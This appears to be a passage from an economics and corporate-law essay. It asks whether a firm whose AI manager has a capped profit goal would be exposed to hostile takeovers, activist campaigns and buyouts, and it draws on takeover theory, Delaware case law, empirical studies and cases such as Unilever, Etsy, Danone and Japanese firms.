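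He later retold the argument for general readers in Reason's *In Defense of the Corporate Coup*. A company's share price depends partly on the quality of its managers, so the shares sell for less than they could if somebody else would manage better. The low price attracts rivals, who offer shareholders a premium over the market price to get enough votes for control. They then install new managers and hope to profit on the shares they bought. Shareholders whose stakes were too small to dismiss a bad manager receive the premium.

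The threat of a takeover can change a firm's behavior even if nobody makes a bid. Holl (1984) distinguishes a takeover that replaces managers from the fear of one, which leads them to change course in time to keep their jobs. Larkfield's directors might build the second plant because they expect that a bidder would otherwise take over and build it. The firm's mandate would then change without appearing in takeover statistics. Holl also doubts that a company can escape this pressure by funding itself entirely from profits, since its managers still have to worry about its share price. So Larkfield is exposed even though it needs no new money.

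Manne was thinking of badly run companies, although McChesney points out that Manne never explained how new managers would make them more valuable. Larkfield's AI manager, however, may wash sheets as cheaply as any competitor. Larkfield's shares are cheap because the manager has been instructed to pursue a limited goal, and a buyer can change that instruction more easily than it can fix an incompetent organisation.

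### Four ways to put pressure on a board

In a hostile takeover the buyer bypasses the board, usually with a tender offer, a public offer to buy shares from their holders at a stated price. In a friendly merger the board negotiates the terms and recommends them to the shareholders. A friendly merger can begin with a hostile bid. In 1981 Mobil offered up to $126 a share for Marathon, an oil company whose stock had sold at $64. Marathon's executives obtained an injunction on antitrust grounds and sold the company to US Steel instead. Tender offers of any kind were rare even then; Manne counted 94 among the 2,400 American mergers of 1982.

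In a private-equity buyout, a fund buys all of a company's shares, largely with borrowed money, and takes the company off the stock exchange. Jensen (1986), in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers*, reported that buyers often put in only one dollar of their own for every ten they borrowed, and that top managers frequently received 15% to 20% of the shares. He wrote that the best candidates were companies with a stable history, plenty of cash and little prospect of growth. On its accounts alone, Larkfield would fit this description well.

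An activist investor buys a small stake and campaigns to change a company's policy or directors. At Larkfield, an activist could publish an estimate of what the second plant would earn and nominate directors who promise to build it.

### What a bid for Larkfield would earn

Investors who require a return of 10% a year will pay $100m for a steady $10m a year, because 10 / 0.10 = 100. With a second plant, Larkfield would earn $15m a year and be worth $150m. The $15m already allows for the cost of the plant's capital, so the construction bill does not reduce the $150m. The value gap, the difference between the firm's value under its present mandate and under a maximizing one, is therefore $50m.

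Suppose a bidder offers $130m for Larkfield, a 30% premium, and spends $5m on bankers, lawyers and finance. If the second plant would raise the firm's value to $150m, the bidder gains $15m. If it would raise the value only to $115m, the bidder loses $20m, and the most it could offer without a loss is $110m, a 10% premium.

Shareholders have usually received much more than that. Michael Jensen, the finance professor who wrote the 1986 article, put the average premium in hostile offers at over 30% historically and about 50% in the 1980s, according to Times Laughingstocks' *Jenson Free Cash Flow Theory*. At a 50% premium, the bidder would pay $155m and lose $5m, so Larkfield could keep its cap even if its value gap were half its market value.

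In general, a bid pays if

V* − V > P + C + D

where V is the firm's value under its present mandate, V* its value under a maximizing one, P the premium, C the cost of making the bid and D the cost of overcoming the board's defences. For Larkfield this gives 50 > 30 + 5 + D, so defences that cost a bidder more than $15m are enough to deter it.

The bidder also has to estimate V* from outside. If it gives the second plant only a 60% chance of success, and expects no gain or loss otherwise, the gap is worth $30m to it, less than the $35m that the premium and costs would take. The bid would also lose money if the site came up for sale only in five years, because the $50m would then be worth about $31m today. A bounded firm is in most danger when a good project is ready to start and outsiders know about it. Larkfield's competitors would probably know about a laundry site in the next city, but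 a pension fund might not.

### Why small shareholders may refuse to sell

The bid at a 30% premium might fail even though it seems to benefit both sides, with a gain of $30m for the shareholders and $15m for the bidder. Grossman and Hart (1980) explained why in *Takeover Bids, the Free-Rider Problem, and the Theory of the Corporation*.

Suppose Larkfield has a million shares, worth $100 each, and the bidder offers $130. A shareholder with a hundred shares owns too few to affect the outcome. If the bid succeeds without her, the new owner lifts the cap and each share she kept is worth $150. If it fails, she has lost nothing by refusing. Every small shareholder is therefore better off refusing, so the bid fails and they are left with $100 a share. To persuade them, the bidder would have to offer $150, which leaves it no profit to cover its $5m of costs. Grossman and Hart concluded that a company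 with scattered shareholders is not necessarily vulnerable to a takeover just because its managers neglect those shareholders' interests.

This helps a board that wants to keep a cap, but bidders have ways around it. One is to buy shares quietly at the market price before making an offer. A 5% stake in Larkfield would gain $2.5m if the bid succeeded, half the cost of the bid. Buying more in secret is difficult because American rules require an investor to disclose a stake soon after it passes 5%.

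Another way is to make holding out pointless. Grossman and Hart considered charter clauses that would let a successful bidder keep some of the gain from shareholders who refused to sell. American law already lets a majority buyer force the remaining shareholders out for cash in many cases, and Amihud, Sundaram and Kahan analyse a similar mechanism as a solution to the free-rider problem. If the woman with a hundred shares expects the new owner to buy her out at $130 anyway, she gains nothing by waiting. Founders who want a cap to last could therefore write a charter that requires the remaining shareholders to approve any such buyout. Small shareholders could then safely hold out for $150, which would make a bid unattractive.

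Activists face a free-rider problem too. According to *Hedge Fund Activism vs. Hostile Takeover Bids* (Burkart and Lee, 2015), shareholders who keep their shares do not help pay for the improvement, and those who sell demand a price that already includes its value. An activist with 5% of Larkfield would gain $2.5m from the second plant, while the other owners would gain $47.5m at no expense. But the activist does not have to buy a majority or pay a premium, so a campaign that costs $1m would still leave it with $1.5m.

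An activist can profit from targeting some firms that no bidder would want to buy. When the maximizing value was only $115m, a takeover at the usual premium lost money. An activist with a 10% stake would gain $1.5m from the same improvement, which is more than the $1m cost of a campaign, provided the other shareholders vote with it. Burkart and Lee add that an activist can broker a takeover, so a campaign about one plant may end in the sale of the whole company.

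### Takeovers that make companies smaller

So far the buyer has wanted Larkfield to grow. Buyers in the best-known theories of takeovers more often want the opposite, and these theories give the strongest reason to doubt premise 3.

Jensen's 1986 article argues that managers tend to expand their companies beyond the best size. Growth increases their power and their pay, which rises with sales, and it creates the new positions needed to reward middle managers with promotions. Managers are most tempted to overexpand when a company has much free cash flow, which Jensen defines as the cash left after funding every project that earns more than its cost of capital. A takeover can stop managers from spending this money when shareholders would rather receive it.

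Jensen's main example is the American oil industry. Crude oil prices rose tenfold between 1973 and the late 1970s, then consumption fell, leaving the industry with high profits and too much capacity. Companies kept exploring, although Jensen cites estimates that their discoveries were worth from less than 60 cents to 90 cents for each dollar spent. They also bought businesses they knew little about. Exxon, for example, bought an office-equipment maker. Three large mergers in the industry then produced gains of over $17bn for shareholders, as the merged companies cut spending on exploration and paid out cash. Phillips and Unocal made similar cuts under the threat of a takeover. When Diamond-Shamrock announced that it would reduce its dividend and spend an additional $100m a year on exploration, its shares fell by 2% that day.

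Takeovers were common when Jensen wrote *The Free Cash Flow Theory of Takeovers*, which gives their value as about $180bn a year in 1985 and 1986. The idea that takeovers can improve a company by shrinking it outlasted that period. *A Theory of Takeovers and Disinvestment* examines why managers are reluctant to shrink their firms and whether the threat of a takeover can overcome that reluctance.

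The British economist Robin Marris had reached a related conclusion in 1964. In his model, managers want the company to grow but also want to keep their jobs, so they watch its valuation ratio, its market value divided by the book value of its assets. Beyond some rate, faster growth means paying smaller dividends and launching weaker products, so the ratio falls and the company becomes a cheap takeover target. *Takeovers and managerial choice* (1981) describes the managers' aim as the fastest growth that still lets the firm survive outside interference. In this model, companies would grow faster without the threat of takeover.

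On this view, a bounded mandate gives shareholders much of what they want. An AI manager with U = min(π, 10) does not want power or promotions and will not buy an office-equipment maker to enlarge its domain. If Larkfield pays out its profit, it already does what Jensen thought managers had to be forced to do. Investors do not generally object to such companies. *Agency Cost of Free Cash Flow, Capital Allocation, and Payouts* reports that firms at the cash-distributing stage of life dominate the public stock markets by value and by earnings.

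The objection shows that takeovers do not favour size as such. Premise 3 is false for many mature businesses, because they have no worthwhile projects left and a buyer would gain nothing by lifting a cap on their growth.

Larkfield remains exposed to a takeover, however, because Jensen counts cash as free only when a firm has no project left that would earn more than its cost of capital. Larkfield's second plant would earn more than that, so by Jensen's standard the company pays out too much. Marris's model leads to the same conclusion. In that model, a company's value first rises and then falls as its growth rate increases from zero. A buyer can profit by slowing a company that Marris's managers have pushed past the peak, or by expanding one like Larkfield that has stopped short of it. To be safe from takeover, a board would need to set the cap at the size where further expansion stops adding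 value, and raise it whenever a good site appeared. That cap would not prevent anything an ordinary profit-seeking board would do.

A bounded firm might at least be hard for bidders to spot. If Larkfield's assets have a book value of $50m, its valuation ratio is 2, which looks healthy. Patrick McNutt's *Marris Model*, a teaching page, gives the rule of thumb that a higher valuation makes a takeover less likely. A bidder who looked only for low ratios would miss Larkfield, because the ratio compares the firm's market value with its past investment, not with what it could be worth.

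In some theories, however, the fear of takeover makes managers expand. *Eat or be eaten* describes managers who buy other companies to avoid becoming targets. Shleifer and Vishny, in *Management entrenchment*, argue that chief executives can become harder to replace by expanding in directions that suit their own talents, because a successor would then run the larger firm less profitably. Larkfield's directors might likewise buy a rival laundry to keep the firm independent and save the cap, but this would break the order to stop expanding.

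### Three laundries with the same target

How a bounded firm uses money above its target matters as much as the target. Suppose three laundries could each earn $15m a year from their existing plants because hotels are busy, but none has a good site for another plant. Each has a profit target of $10m a year. The first pays any surplus to its shareholders. The second lowers its prices so that its profit stays at $10m. The third pays out $10m a year and banks the other $5m, so after ten years it holds $50m, ignoring interest. Assume its shareholders no longer expect to receive this money and so value their shares at only $100m.

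| Laundry | Market value under present policy | Value to a buyer who changes it | Bidder's result after a 30% premium and $5m of costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays out the surplus | $150m | $150m | Loses $50m |
| Lowers its prices | $100m | $150m | Gains $15m |
| Hoards cash for ten years | $100m | $200m | Gains $65m |

The laundry that hoards cash is the most exposed to a takeover, and its exposure grows each year as the cash accumulates. A bidder can repay part of the purchase price with the laundry's own money. Jensen named two kinds of target, badly managed companies and companies like this one, which have done exceptionally well and refuse to pay out their cash. The gap between the share price and the firm's value would be smaller if shareholders thought they might still receive some of the cash.

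The price-cutter is nearly as easy to exploit, because a new owner can raise prices without building anything. The table overstates its gap if low prices keep out competitors or hold on to customers who would leave after an increase, as Craigslist's free listings may have done.

A buyer has nothing to gain from the laundry that pays out its surplus, even though its AI manager has a bounded mandate. Larkfield also pays out its whole profit, but it remains a target because it has a good site that it refuses to use. The danger would be smaller for a larger firm. If the laundry worth $150m turned down a project worth $50m, a bidder would earn nothing, because a 30% premium on the whole company ($45m) and $5m of costs would use up the gain from the project.

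An AI manager can move a firm from the safe row of the table to a dangerous one without anyone deciding that it should, for instance by spending the surplus on spare boilers. Unless the mandate requires the firm to pay the surplus out to shareholders, this spending would lower the share price, and a buyer could profit by taking over the firm and ending the spending.

### What directors may do when a bid arrives

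Directors can raise D, the cost of overcoming their defences. Delaware's main test for such measures, from *Unocal v. Mesa Petroleum* (1985), is whether the directors responded reasonably to a real threat. Mesa, the company of the corporate raider T. Boone Pickens, offered $54 in cash for just enough Unocal shares to reach a majority. The remaining shareholders would get debt securities that the board considered worth much less. This reversed the free-rider problem by giving shareholders a reason to sell early even at a poor price. Unocal's directors offered to buy shares back at $72 from everyone except Mesa, and the Delaware Supreme Court allowed it. The rights plan at craigslist later failed the same test.

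A poison pill often stops a bidder at 10% to 20% of the shares. The bidder can then ask shareholders to elect directors who will cancel the pill. If the company also has a staggered board, as craigslist did, the bidder has to win at two annual meetings. In 2011 William Chandler, the judge in the craigslist case, upheld this combination at Airgas, an industrial gas supplier that had refused $70 a share from Air Products. Airgas's directors believed the company was worth at least $78 a share. Chandler thought the shareholders had enough information to decide for themselves, but he considered himself bound by earlier rulings. In 2015 Airgas agreed to a sale at $143 a share.

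Airgas's directors relied on the idea that a company has an intrinsic value, which may differ from its share price. Wachter calls this idea enigmatic in *Takeover Defense When Financial Markets Are (Only) Relatively Efficient*. A board can invoke it, sincerely or not, to reject an offer well above the market price.

This defence suits a company whose plans are undervalued better than one with a limited mandate. Larkfield is worth $100m as its directors intend to run it, and the bid is $130m. To call the bid inadequate, the directors would have to say that Larkfield could be worth $150m. That would amount to arguing for the second plant, and shareholders might reasonably ask them to build it.

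The directors would have a better case if they had adopted the cap to control risk. They could then argue that the bidder has overestimated V* by ignoring what an open-ended goal might cost the firm, provided they had investigated the risk and believed what they said.

Directors have less freedom once they decide to sell. In *Revlon v. MacAndrews & Forbes* (1986), the cosmetics company Revlon was resisting a takeover by Pantry Pride, whose offers rose from $47.50 a share to $56.25. Revlon's board agreed to sell to a buyout firm, Forstmann Little, for $57.25 and gave it contractual advantages that would in effect end the bidding. The board did this partly to protect the holders of Revlon's notes, who were threatening to sue. The Delaware Supreme Court ruled that once a break-up or sale of the company had become inevitable, the directors had to get the best price for the shareholders and could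 no longer trade that price against anyone else's interests.

At that point, whether a limited mandate survives depends only on price. A buyer who would keep Larkfield's cap can afford at most about $95m after costs, while a buyer who would lift it can pay up to $145m. Directors would breach their duty if they sold to the first buyer because it promised to respect the mandate.

An unsolicited bid does not itself trigger this duty, so Larkfield's directors can try to keep the firm independent. A majority owner who sells only her own shares usually has more freedom to choose a buyer than the directors do. She could accept a lower price from a buyer who promised to keep the cap, but she would need a contract to enforce that promise.

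Canadian directors have more freedom to weigh other interests against price. In 2007 a group led by the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan agreed to buy BCE, the parent of the telephone company Bell Canada, for about 40% more than its earlier share price. The buyers planned to make Bell Canada liable for C$30bn of debt, and its existing bonds lost about a fifth of their value. The bondholders sued, and the Supreme Court of Canada ruled against them in 2008. But it held that directors owe their duty to the corporation, and that no rule puts shareholders' interests ahead of everyone else's when a company is sold. The buyout collapsed that December, when accountants concluded that the indebted company would not be solvent.

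If Larkfield were Canadian, its directors could openly consider its employees and customers in a sale and accept a lower price. But they would find it harder to block a sale, because Canadian securities regulators generally allow a poison pill only for a limited time and then leave the decision to shareholders. A Delaware board has stronger defences but must justify them in terms of shareholders' interests.

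### Twitter's sale and the public benefit alternative

Twitter had no profit cap, but its directors faced the same choice a bounded firm's board would face if a buyer offered far more than the company was worth under the board's plan. In April 2022 Elon Musk, who had already bought about 9% of the company, offered $54.20 a share, or about $44bn, which was 38% above the price before he disclosed his stake. The board adopted a poison pill the next day and accepted the offer ten days later.

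Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, used Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter to explain public benefit corporations in an Associated Press article published by Boston 25 News. He said that even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk was the wrong person to police a public square, refusing to sell would have breached their duties, because Musk's offer was so far above their advisers' valuation.

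The Airgas ruling suggests that Gadinis puts this too strongly. Directors who honestly believed that Twitter was worth more than $54.20 a share could have kept the pill in place. Twitter's board could not rely on such a belief, because its own advisers considered the price fair, and distrust of the buyer would have been a weak reason to keep the pill. The board agreed to sell, and when Musk tried to withdraw in July, as technology shares were falling, Twitter sued to make him complete the purchase. He did so in October.

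If Twitter had been a PBC with open public debate as its stated benefit, the directors could have weighed the buyer's plans for the site in their own right when deciding whether to sell. They might have refused him, demanded commitments about how he would run the site, or accepted a lower offer from someone else. Delaware's statute protects a PBC board's balancing decisions, and that protection could have covered any of these choices.

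If Twitter had been a public benefit corporation (PBC), its directors would still have had to weigh the public benefit against roughly $12bn of extra money for shareholders, and the statute would have protected a decision to sell as well. Shareholders would also have kept their vote. Musk could have nominated his own directors, although Twitter's staggered board would have delayed him. A majority of shareholders who wanted his money could eventually have elected them and voted to give up PBC status.

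A PBC board also needs to point to a public benefit that the bid would damage. Suppose Larkfield's charter named secure local jobs and the directors rejected the $130m offer on that ground. The bidder could answer that it would keep the existing plant open, hire people for another one in the next city, and make the firm less dependent on one set of machines. To justify the rejection, the directors would have to show that an AI manager with an open-ended goal would put the existing jobs at risk.

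## What takeovers and activist campaigns have done to such firms

According to Premise 3, somebody will buy control of a firm with a limited goal and replace the goal. Economists have not been able to observe this, because listed companies do not set a level of profit at which their managers should stop seeking more. They have instead studied ordinary companies whose managers forgo profit for their own reasons, looking at who bids for these companies, what the buyers change, and how managers behave when the threat of a takeover falls.

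### Which companies attracted hostile bids

Morck, Shleifer and Vishny (1988), in *Characteristics of Targets of Hostile and Friendly Takeovers*, followed the 454 listed companies in Fortune's 1980 ranking of large American industrial firms. Between 1981 and 1985, other companies, investors or the firms' own managers bought 82 of them. The economists classed 42 of these purchases as friendly, meaning the board had negotiated the first bid in advance or accepted it unchanged, and the other 40 as hostile.

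They compared the companies by Tobin's q, a firm's market value divided by the cost of replacing its plants, equipment and other tangible assets. The average q was 0.85 for the whole sample, 0.80 for friendly targets and 0.52 for hostile ones, so a raider could buy a hostile target's assets for about half the cost of replacing them. Hostile targets were also older than the average company and invested 58% of their income, compared with 70% for the average company.

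Most of the difference in q was between industries. A company was more likely to receive a hostile bid if its whole industry had a low q, but having a lower q than others in its industry had no statistically reliable effect. Morck and his colleagues mention steel and textile firms, where managers may have opposed shutdowns that would enrich shareholders at the employees' expense. Larkfield is worth twice the book value of its assets, so it does not resemble these targets.

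One group in the sample resembles it more closely, the quarter or so of companies run by founders or their relatives. Over the five years, 2.7% of these went to a buyer whose first bid was hostile, against 8.5% of the rest, leaving aside purchases by a firm's own managers. But they were about twice as likely to be sold in a friendly deal. Of the 14 founder-run companies that another party bought this way, 11 were sold because the founder or the family wanted to get out. Morck and colleagues suggest one possible explanation of the high prices, which is that some founders had expanded too little because issuing shares to pay for growth would have diluted the family's stake. If a founder ran Larkfield, its cap would therefore be at risk when she retired and sold, even without a hostile bid.

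### Did the targets perform badly?

If takeovers correct bad management, the targets should have done worse than similar companies before the bid. Franks and Mayer (1996), in *Hostile takeovers and the correction of managerial failure*, tested this on 33 successful hostile takeovers that began in Britain in 1985 and 1986. They compared each target's share returns over the previous five years with those of a similar-sized company in the same industry that did not merge. The difference was not statistically significant, yet the buyers paid high premiums, replaced many directors and restructured heavily. Franks and Mayer concluded that the dismissed directors were not being punished for past failure.

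Another British study, *Ownership structure, managerial turnover and takeovers* (1998), did find lower returns and profitability at hostile targets than at friendly ones. Both results can be true if companies that agree to a friendly sale tend to be doing well.

Agrawal and Jaffe (2003), in *Do Takeover Targets Underperform?*, repeated the test on a large sample, using both profits and share returns, and found little evidence of poor performance, even among the takeovers most likely to be aimed at bad managers. Their review of earlier work, *The Disciplinary Motive for Takeovers*, shows how much the answer depends on the sample and the benchmark. In one study of 95 tender offers, the targets' shares lagged by 56% over ten years. In another study, of 85 mergers, the targets' shares beat the market by 13% between five and two years before the announcement.

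This is weaker evidence against premise 3 than it seems. Share returns measure a company's performance relative to what investors already expect. If investors have always known about Larkfield's cap, the share price already reflects it and shareholders earn a normal return. Larkfield would pass every one of these tests even though it had not built a second plant worth $50m to a buyer.

Mitchell and Lehn's 1990 study of 1,158 companies, also in the review, fits the premise less well. It found that companies whose own acquisitions had disappointed investors were more likely to become targets later. The bidders were going after managers who had expanded badly, and no bounded firm has that fault.

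### A new goal or lower costs

A buyer can raise a company's profit without changing its purpose. If a new owner of Larkfield renegotiated the detergent contract and kept the firm at one plant, profit would rise but the AI manager's mandate would stay the same. The mandate would change only if the firm started accepting projects it had refused on principle, or stopped doing something it had done even though it knew this reduced profit.

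In *Hostile Takeovers in the 1980s*, Bhagat, Shleifer and Vishny (1990) examined all 62 American hostile contests from 1984 to 1986 with a price of at least $50m. Of the targets, 50 were acquired and 12 stayed independent. The takeovers mainly broke up conglomerates, whose divisions went to companies already in the same line of business. Layoffs accounted for only a small part of the takeover premiums.

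In Britain, Thompson and co-authors compared hostile and friendly takeovers between 1983 and 1996. Both kinds cut the demand for labour by about 7.5% almost at once, so staff cuts were normal in any merger. After hostile takeovers, total employment and output also fell substantially, apparently because the new owners sold off so much of the business. Selling businesses that the old managers had wanted to keep comes closer to replacing a firm's goal than cutting staff does. The goal that hostile buyers overturned was usually to be large or diversified, as Jensen's theory of wasted cash would predict, and these studies contain no group of companies that raiders bought to make them grow.

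### What managers did when the threat weakened

Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003), in *Enjoying the Quiet Life?*, studied the effect of the threat of takeover alone by looking at American states that made hostile takeovers harder. Between 1985 and 1991, 30 states passed business combination laws, which barred a hostile buyer for three to five years from merging with its target or selling the target's assets unless the board had agreed in advance. Hostile buyers often relied on such sales to repay their loans, so the laws gave boards something close to a veto.

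Each state's law covered companies incorporated there, wherever their factories were. If a Delaware company and a California company each had a factory in New York, both factories faced the same local economy, but only the Delaware company gained protection when Delaware passed its law in 1988. Bertrand and Mullainathan made comparisons of this kind using census records on American manufacturing plants from 1976 to 1995, about 224,000 yearly observations.

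| Outcome | Average in the sample | Change after a business combination law |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly wage of production workers | $7.60 | Up 1.3% |
| Wages in head offices and other support offices | not given | Up about 4% |
| Chance that a company closes or sells a plant in a year | 9% | Down 2.5 percentage points |
| Chance that a plant is newly built or newly bought | about 6.5% | Down 1.9 percentage points |
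| Yearly return on capital | 21% | Down 0.8 percentage points |
| Size of the company | 11.5 plants | No significant change |

Managers at these companies allowed higher pay and ageing factories, and avoided difficult decisions. The title of "Enjoying the Quiet Life?" comes from the economist John Hicks, who wrote in 1935 that the best of all monopoly profits is a quiet life. Closing a plant means confronting a union, and opening one means finding a project and upsetting the balance among managers, so protected managers did less of both. Only office staff grew, by 8% to 11%.

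The fall in new plants is the best evidence in this literature for premise 3. Companies protected from takeovers added new plants almost 30% less often, and construction of plants fell about as much as purchases. If this is right, fear of a takeover had been pushing ordinary managers to add plants they would not otherwise have added, and Larkfield's directors would feel the same pressure.

Some of the details are less certain. Protected companies opened unusually many plants in the year before the law passed, which makes the later drop in openings look sharper than it would after a more typical year. Spending on existing plants did not change. In one version of the analysis, which lets plants of different sizes respond differently to each year's events, the fall in the return on capital shrinks to 0.2 points, too little to distinguish from chance.

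### The dispute over the antitakeover laws

More than 40 later papers used the same laws to measure the effects of takeover protection. In *Institutional and political economy considerations in natural experiments* (2015), Karpoff and Wittry argue that the method rests on a misreading of the history. They published a revised version in 2018 as *Institutional and Legal Context in Natural Experiments*.

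Bertrand and Mullainathan treated the years before each law as a time of low protection. But 38 states had earlier passed another kind of antitakeover law, which often let officials delay an offer repeatedly. A Supreme Court ruling ended those laws in June 1982. Massachusetts companies, for example, had very strong protection from 1976 to 1982, little for the next few years, and more again from 1987, when the state passed a different law two years before its business combination law. A fall in investment after 1989 could therefore reflect either more protection than in 1985 or less than in 1980.

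Many companies also had defences of their own, and some had lobbied for the laws because they expected a bid. Bertrand and Mullainathan themselves mention that executives of the bus company Greyhound practically wrote Arizona's law. Such a company's circumstances partly caused the law, so its case is not a clean test of the law's effects.

When Karpoff and Wittry repeated the tests accounting for these facts, the effect of business combination laws lost statistical significance for four of seven company measures, which included return on assets, capital spending and cash holdings. Among companies with their own defences, none of the seven effects was significant. They also retested patents, but not plant openings and closures, so the finding that matters most for Larkfield is less credible but has not been refuted. They do not conclude that protection is irrelevant. In several of their tests,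 laws that authorize poison pills explained the outcomes, rather than business combination laws.

Cain, McKeon and Solomon (2017), in *Do Takeover Laws Matter?*, counted hostile bids directly over five decades and tested whether 17 legal changes affected their number. Business combination and poison pill laws had no visible effect, while laws requiring a bidder to pay all shareholders a fair price reduced the number of bids. Companies with more legal protection overall were worth less, but received higher premiums when somebody did bid. If the threat of takeover restrains managers, one would expect protection to lower a company's value. But most of the research assumes that the particular laws it studies changed that threat, and these findings cast doubt on that assumption.

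### How often it happens

In the 1980s, hostile takeovers were rare for any one company but frequent enough to worry a board. Over five years, 40 of the 454 companies that Morck and his colleagues followed (8.8%) lost their independence after a hostile first bid. At that rate, a typical company would have had about a 30% chance of losing its independence this way within twenty years.

Hostile bids have become less common, but they still happen. According to Cain and colleagues, they made up 40% of all mergers and acquisitions by number in 1967 and about 5% in 2013. In December 2025 the media company Paramount offered $30 a share directly to the shareholders of Warner Bros. Discovery, after that company's board had agreed to sell its film studios and streaming business to Netflix.

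Activist campaigns are now the more common form of pressure. Investment banks that track them counted roughly 250 worldwide in 2025, close to or above the previous peak in 2018. These counts generally leave out small companies, so a campaign against a laundry worth $100m would not appear.

### What activists ask for

*Hedge Fund Activism, Corporate Governance, and Firm Performance* (Brav, Jiang, Partnoy and Thomas, 2008) covers about 1,000 campaigns by American hedge funds between 2001 and 2006. The funds typically held less than a tenth of the shares and rarely sought control. They chose profitable companies whose shares were cheap relative to their assets. In about half the campaigns they stated no demand beyond raising shareholder value, and in the others they asked for changes such as a larger dividend or the sale of a division or the whole company. The funds achieved at least part of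 what they wanted in two thirds of the campaigns. Around the announcement of a campaign, the company's share price rose by about 7% more than the market, and it did not fall back in the following year. Afterwards the companies paid out more cash and replaced their chief executives more often.

Economists disagree about the long-run effects of activist campaigns. Bebchuk, Brav and Jiang (2015), in *The Long-Term Effects of Hedge Fund Activism*, followed about 2,000 campaigns for five years and found that operating performance improved and did not decline later. Cremers and co-authors replied that struggling companies often recover anyway, and that the targets gained less value than similar companies that activists had left alone. DeHaan, Larcker and McClure (2019), in *Long-Term Economic Consequences of Hedge Fund Activist Interventions*, found that the long-run gains to shareholders came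 from the smallest fifth of targets, companies worth about $22m on average. When they weighted companies by size, the gains were indistinguishable from zero.

This dispute is about whether activism creates value, but an activist can change a firm's mandate even if its plan is wrong. Larkfield's directors would lose their seats if shareholders believed the second plant would earn $5m a year, whether or not it later did.

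The usual demands also make little sense for Larkfield, which already pays out its whole profit and has no divisions to sell. An activist could ask it only to build the plant or sell the company, and the second request may be the greater danger. Boyson, Gantchev and Shivdasani (2015), in *Activism Mergers*, found that the targets of activist campaigns were six to eight times as likely to receive a takeover bid as companies in which the same funds held shares without campaigning. This may be partly because funds campaign where they already expect a buyer. Even when the bid failed, the target's share price rose over the long run, and its operating and financial policies changed.

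### Three companies with broader aims

Samples of this kind don't record what a company was trying to achieve, so the evidence has to come from individual firms that announced aims beyond profit and then came under pressure. Unilever, Etsy and Danone are the best known, but none of them had a limited goal, and all three wanted to grow.

#### Unilever

Paul Polman became chief executive of Unilever, the maker of Dove soap and Hellmann's mayonnaise, in 2009 and soon stopped giving investors quarterly profit forecasts. From 2010 the company followed a Sustainable Living Plan, which aimed to double its sales while halving the environmental footprint of its products.

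In February 2017 the American food company Kraft Heinz offered $143bn for Unilever, 18% above the market price. Its backers, the investment firm 3G Capital and Warren Buffett's Berkshire Hathaway, were known for deep cost cuts. Unilever refused, and Kraft Heinz withdrew two days after the offer became public. Less than two months later, Unilever promised to raise its operating margin from 16.4% to 20% by 2020, to buy back €5bn of its own shares and to sell or spin off its margarine business.

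This mostly changed Unilever's pace and costs while leaving its old goal in place. The Living Plan ran until 2020 as intended, and Polman stayed until the end of 2018. Unilever had started a programme in 2016 that made departments justify every expense from zero, so some savings would have come without the bid. But the margin target gave shareholders a promise with a deadline that they could enforce, while no comparable group could enforce the environmental goals. Kraft Heinz may also have overestimated what Unilever would be worth under its ownership. It wrote down the value of its own brands by $15.4bn in 2019, and its shares fell by more than a quarter in a day. Unilever's shareholders would have been paid partly in those shares.

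#### Etsy

Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade goods, was certified by the non-profit B Lab as a B Corp, a company that meets social and environmental standards. It kept the certification when it listed its shares in 2015. In May 2017 Black-and-White Capital, a fund with about 2% of the shares, published a letter that criticized Etsy's spending and urged it to consider a sale. The same day, the board replaced the chief executive, Chad Dickerson, with one of its own members, Josh Silverman. The private-equity firm TPG and another investor were buying shares at about the same time. Etsy cut more than 200 jobs that spring, over a fifth of its staff.

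Silverman told employees to concentrate on increasing sales through the site. He closed projects that did not contribute to this and disbanded the team responsible for the company's social and environmental work. B Lab required Etsy to become a public benefit corporation by the end of 2017 to keep its certificate. In November the company declined and let the certificate lapse.

Of the three cases, this comes closest to replacing a goal, because Etsy gave up a commitment along with the staff who carried it out. But its finances could also explain why it changed chief executive. Etsy had lost about $30m in 2016, its costs were growing quickly, and its shares were trading below their initial offering price. A board with no interest in social aims might have dismissed Dickerson too. Weak results explain the job cuts better than they explain the lapsed certificate, since a public benefit corporation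 can also cut costs.

#### Danone

In June 2020, shareholders of Danone, the French yogurt and bottled-water company, approved its conversion into an *entreprise à mission* with 99% of the votes cast. This French legal status let Danone write social and environmental aims into its articles. Nine months later the board dismissed Emmanuel Faber, the chairman and chief executive who had proposed the change.

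Bluebell Capital, a small London fund with a tiny stake, and Artisan Partners, an American investor with about 3%, had campaigned for a new leader. They pointed to Danone's results. Its shares had lost about a quarter of their value in 2020, while those of Nestlé, its largest rival, were almost unchanged. Fewer people had bought bottled water in cafés and airports during the pandemic. Faber's reorganization, which would cut up to 2,000 jobs, had annoyed some of his allies as well as his critics.

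Danone kept its legal status and its mission after Faber left. In 2022 the next chief executive, Antoine de Saint-Affrique, announced a plan to increase sales by 3% to 5% a year, grow operating profit faster than sales from 2023, and sell weaker brands. Although the formal goal stayed the same, a successor who has seen why Faber lost his job may weigh its two halves differently.

All three companies came under pressure when results were disappointing or when a bidder believed results could be much better. Shareholders had accepted the broader aims for years until then. Larkfield's cap differs from those aims because it prevents the firm from responding to the pressure. Unilever could promise a higher margin and keep its environmental plan, but Larkfield cannot promise more than $10m a year without giving up its mandate.

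### Japan and the companies that kept their cash

Japanese companies were long among the most sheltered from shareholder pressure. Like the hypothetical laundry that banks its surplus, many held large reserves of cash. Many also held shares in each other, and directors could ignore a hostile bidder with little risk. In 2022, about half of the companies in the Tokyo Stock Exchange's top section had a market value below their book value.

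The state has since made such companies easier to approach. In March 2023 the exchange asked them to publish plans for improving their returns and share prices. In August the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry issued guidelines telling boards to give sincere consideration to any serious offer. The guidelines also drop the word "hostile" and refer instead to bids made without the board's consent. Soon afterwards the machine-tool maker Takisawa accepted an unsolicited offer from Nidec, a motor manufacturer.

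Other boards still resist. When Nidec bid for another machine-tool maker, Makino, in 2025, Makino prepared a poison pill, a Tokyo court declined to block it, and Nidec gave up. The Canadian retailer Alimentation Couche-Tard spent almost a year pursuing Seven & i, the owner of the 7-Eleven convenience stores, and withdrew an offer of about ¥7tn in July 2025. By then Seven & i had replaced its chief executive, agreed to sell its supermarkets and promised to buy back ¥2tn of its own shares. The bid failed but, as at Unilever, it changed the company's plans.

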